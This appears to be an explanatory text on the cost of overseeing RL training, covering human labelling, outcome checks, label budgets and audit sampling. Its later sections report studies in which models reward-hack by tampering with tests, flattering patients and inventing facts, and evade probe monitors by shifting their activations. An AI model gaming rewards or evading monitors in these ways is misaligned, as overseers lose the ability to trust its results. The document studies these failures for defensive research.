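Training needs far more scores than people can give. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems for 400 steps with 256 replies per step, or 102,400 replies in one run. A person spending three minutes on each reply would need 5,120 hours to score them all, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

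A simple way to write the cost of overseeing a run is

$$C = E + N\,(h + c) + A$$

where E is the one-off engineering, N is the number of judgements, h and c are the human time and computing per judgement, and A is the cost of auditing the judge. Once a program or a trained model gives the scores, h drops to zero, but people still have to build the judge and check it.

| Design | Human time per judgement | One-off engineering | Computing per judgement | Auditing the judge |
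|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output grading | Up to 3 minutes per answer, 10 per program | A million replies from real users | One pass of a reward model | Three outside models regrade new credits every 25 updates |
| Process supervision | 6–11 step labels per solution; minutes: — | Screening: 21 of 91 candidates qualified | One pass over the whole solution | 20% of problems labelled twice |
| Outcome verification | None once the check exists | Over 40 hours per task | About seven scripted checks | 120 runs compared with human verdicts |
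| World-state estimate | None once the judge exists | — | Up to two rounds of probing | 614 runs with known outcomes |

A dash means the figure is missing, not zero, and other projects may have published one. For output grading, the times are the time limits from Wen and colleagues' human study, Meta used the million replies to train its model of users' heart reactions, and the regrading comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' work on rubrics. The process figures come from Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues. Cognition reported the 40 hours for FrontierCode, and the scripted checks and 120 runs come from OpenComputer. The last row describes Wang, Lu and colleagues' trained judge. The figures can't be added up because their units differ too much, but they show where each design needs people.

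### Paying for step labels

A final-answer label takes very little work to write. On grade-school maths problems, Uesato and colleagues count 1–4 tokens of supervision per question for a final answer and hundreds for a written solution. The two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy, so final answers are the better choice when nobody needs the reasoning to be right.

Labelling steps requires people who can follow the solution. To qualify, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and 70 of the 91 failed. The researchers later removed four of the remaining 21 annotators for disagreeing too often with the others, and lost 21% of the labelled data as a result. They had also asked annotators to write a corrected version of each faulty step, but dropped this request because the task was hard to explain and they had no easy way to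 measure agreement.

Annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of the training solutions that two people had labelled. For solutions with correct final answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. Step labels are therefore least reliable on the solutions where checking the final answer can't reveal bad reasoning.

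Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000, discarding those used for quality control and those on steps that the labeller couldn't finish judging. Labellers had to match the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting, and each later round contained another 10–20 control problems. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) includes such controls in the labelling budget, along with bonuses for answering them correctly, because human labellers may rely on AI tools, which makes the quality of a label depend on what the developer pays for effort.

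Choosing which solutions to label reduces labelling work more than speeding up the labellers does. Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling a set made up mostly of convincing wrong solutions is 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The estimate comes from experiments on small models, in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Retraining the model that chose the solutions brought no further gain and made the process unstable.

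Sampled step labels replace this human work with computation. Even with the binary search described earlier, labeling one 16-step solution takes 32 completions, at eight per test. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for faulty steps that look sound because the sampling model repaired them. It also refines the labels over several rounds, which reduces the saving.

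### Building a check or probing a machine

An outcome check takes a lot of human work to write but little to repeat. Suppose a task takes 40 hours to build, as in FrontierCode, and a training run makes 16 attempts at it. Each judgement then takes two and a half hours of human work. If the developer can use the task for 1,600 attempts, that falls to 90 seconds. Language models can write the checks with less human work, but somebody still has to find the faulty ones. OpenComputer compared scripts with a language-model judge and found 76 wrong scripts in 450 tasks.

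A judge that probes the machine needs no new script for each task, but every inspection uses computing power. In one example from Wang, Lu and colleagues, the judge had to confirm that an agent had switched off a setting in a presentation program. When the request named only the setting, the probe searched for nine steps and failed. The trained judge also named the menu containing the setting, and the probe needed two steps.

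Across three benchmarks, the trained judge used 47.6–59.8% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt. The first round of probing brought most of the gain in agreement with the official checkers, and two rounds were enough. A 4-billion-parameter probe did about as well as a 35-billion-parameter one. This approach still depends on existing outcome checks, because the researchers trained the judge with the benchmark's own checker. The judge then worked on phone and web tasks without further training, though less accurately on the web, so one set of checks can support judging elsewhere.

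### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few labels from experts or many more from a less accurate source. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) describes label sources by their variance and bias. Buying more labels averages out variance, which is random error, but doesn't reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average quality of a certain kind of reply. Expert labels cost $1 each, have no bias and have a random error of 0.5. Cheap labels cost $0.10, have the same random error and are 0.1 too high on average. With a budget of B dollars, the expected squared errors are

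$$\text{expert: } \frac{0.25}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{cheap: } 0.1^2 + \frac{0.25}{10B}$$

| Budget | Typical error with cheap labels | Typical error with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| $22.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The cheap labels work better than expert labels on budgets below $22.50 because the same money buys ten times as many of them. Above $22.50, expert labels work better because the cheap labels' bias outweighs their greater number.

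Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern when they trained language models on yes-or-no classification tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 in an imaginary currency and a label from a much smaller model at $0.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

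| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, a 90% share of cheap labels means about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind. At $1,025, only about $40 goes to cheap labels. Adding two labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, at almost no extra cost.

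Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 labels were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's ability, while even 1,024 didn't reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's training service may include its own optimisations, but it suggests that a few good labels become the better choice as models improve.

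Mallen and Belrose didn't test reinforcement learning, where bias is more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit it.

Later studies get more use out of a small set of real labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a probe fitted to 500 real preference labels was used to label other replies. Models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as models trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real ones.

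*MemReward* (2026) used true rewards for 20% of the training data, predicted the rest, and came close to the results of full supervision. The predicted rewards may have contributed little to that result. When the researchers flipped half of them at random, which removes all their information, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score fell by only 1.01 points.

How many wrong labels a developer can accept also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but a Llama model learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. A developer who measured one model's tolerance for wrong labels could therefore badly misjudge another's.

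### How long an audit takes

The following example uses invented figures and doesn't come from any study. Suppose that 1% of the runs a judge accepts use an exploit, and that an auditor who inspects such a run always recognises it. The probability that n random audits all miss the exploit is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

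which means 299 audits, or about 25 hours at five minutes each.

Now suppose a monitor flags 5% of accepted runs, including 60% of those that use the exploit. Of 10,000 accepted runs, 100 use the exploit. The monitor flags 500 runs, and 60 of them (12%) use the exploit.

| Share of audited runs that use the exploit | Audits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1% (random audits in the example) | 299 | 25 hours |
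| 12% (audits of flagged runs) | 24 | 2 hours |

Targeting cuts the work by more than 90%, but only for exploits that the monitor tends to flag. Targeted audits cannot find an exploit that the monitor never flags. A developer could add 150 random audits to the 24 targeted ones, for a total of 14.5 hours. The random audits would have a 78% chance of finding an unflagged exploit of the same frequency.

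If auditors recognise the exploit only half the time, the number of random audits needed doubles to 598, or 50 hours of work. Half is realistic for code, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. The developer also has to repeat the audit during training, because an exploit that is absent at step 100 may be common by step 300.

Finding an exploit takes much less work than correcting it. Moya and colleagues' correction worked well with audits of a quarter of the accepted answers. In a run of 102,400 answers with half accepted, that would take 12,800 audits and more than 1,000 hours.

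### Training with an imperfect monitor

A monitor can also flag suspicious runs as they happen during training. Penalising flagged runs can leave in place the cheating that the monitor misses.

Wong and colleagues tested how to limit this problem with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and repeated every experiment ten times. They built three environments in which the model learned to hack without being prompted to. In the coding environment, it could interfere with the tests. In a medical chat, it earned full reward for matching a doctor's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. They used two monitors, a probe on the policy's activations and a language model acting as a judge.

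With an ordinary penalty, most coding runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did better, even when they were less accurate. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy cut the average reward for a hack to 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. This agrees with the earlier finding that policies learn to exploit a checker's persistent errors but not its random ones.

Four language-model judges had similar accuracy on a fixed test before training but differed once training began. The policy solved 19.4% of problems when trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with the less capable Qwen3 235B. A developer who chose the cheaper judge based on the fixed test would have ended up with a weaker policy.

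Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking. Stronger ones stopped more of it, but under the harshest setting 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged runs from training instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe kept the policy from shifting its activations to evade the monitor, although some hacking remained. Screening with a language-model judge brought no benefit.

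Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking when the untrained model could solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%. Hacking has less of an advantage when honest attempts often succeed, and adding easier problems requires very little oversight.

The researchers then combined these lessons in the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, added easier problems, and either switched to a stronger judge or used the probe for screening.

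| Environment and monitor | Effect of an ordinary penalty on hacking | Change in hacking with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | −86.2 points |

The probe did poorly on biographies because its training examples differed from the hacks the policy produced. It detected 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those the policy produced. A probe trained on hacks from earlier coding runs worked much better, but the developer first has to let several runs go wrong to collect those hacks.

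The study covers one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood in advance. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring doesn't replace designing the environment carefully.

### Confining what flagged runs teach

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, keep the monitor out of the reward altogether. Their method, GRAFT, uses it to decide which part of the model learns from each run:

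1. The developer freezes the model and adds two sets of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on and receives the ordinary, flawed reward.
3. An unflagged run updates both adapters. A flagged run updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains by itself on similar tasks, ideally ones that offer no way to cheat.
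5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The policy gains nothing by avoiding the monitor, because a flagged run earns the same reward as an unflagged one.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. With a reward penalty, the model still cheated in about 26% of replies. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of replies before one of its two adapters was deleted, and in almost none afterward. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. When every run updated both adapters, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, so the monitor's information helped reduce cheating.

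The undetected kinds of cheating never became established in this experiment, probably because the model had already found an easy hack that earned full reward. When most attempts at a puzzle earn full reward, another hack scores hardly above average, and its Ψ is close to zero. Deleting the forget adapter then removes the hack the model did learn. This explanation doesn't cover some smaller experiments, in which the model used undetected hacks throughout training and GRAFT still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter had learned something general about hacking, but they describe their evidence as limited.

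Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded agent runs, half of which contained hacks, with only a fifth of the hacks labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on data with every hack removed cheated on about 30% of them. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction isn't always desirable, and they trained only one model per method.

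GRAFT often improves the model less at its task than a penalty does, because some useful learning ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. Tasks that offer no way to cheat may also be hard to find. Skipping the retain adapter's separate training made no significant difference on the puzzles, but it reduced task performance to almost zero in two of six toy environments.

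The method also needs a monitor that recognises some of the hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to avoid the need for labelled examples by starting one adapter in a state associated with hacking, so that updates from hacks would collect there. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods that used labels removed nearly all of it.

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail. They didn't test a language model as the monitor or measure how often penalties fail in practice. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for GRAFT, but would still need random audits to find out whether a hack that every monitor misses has survived.
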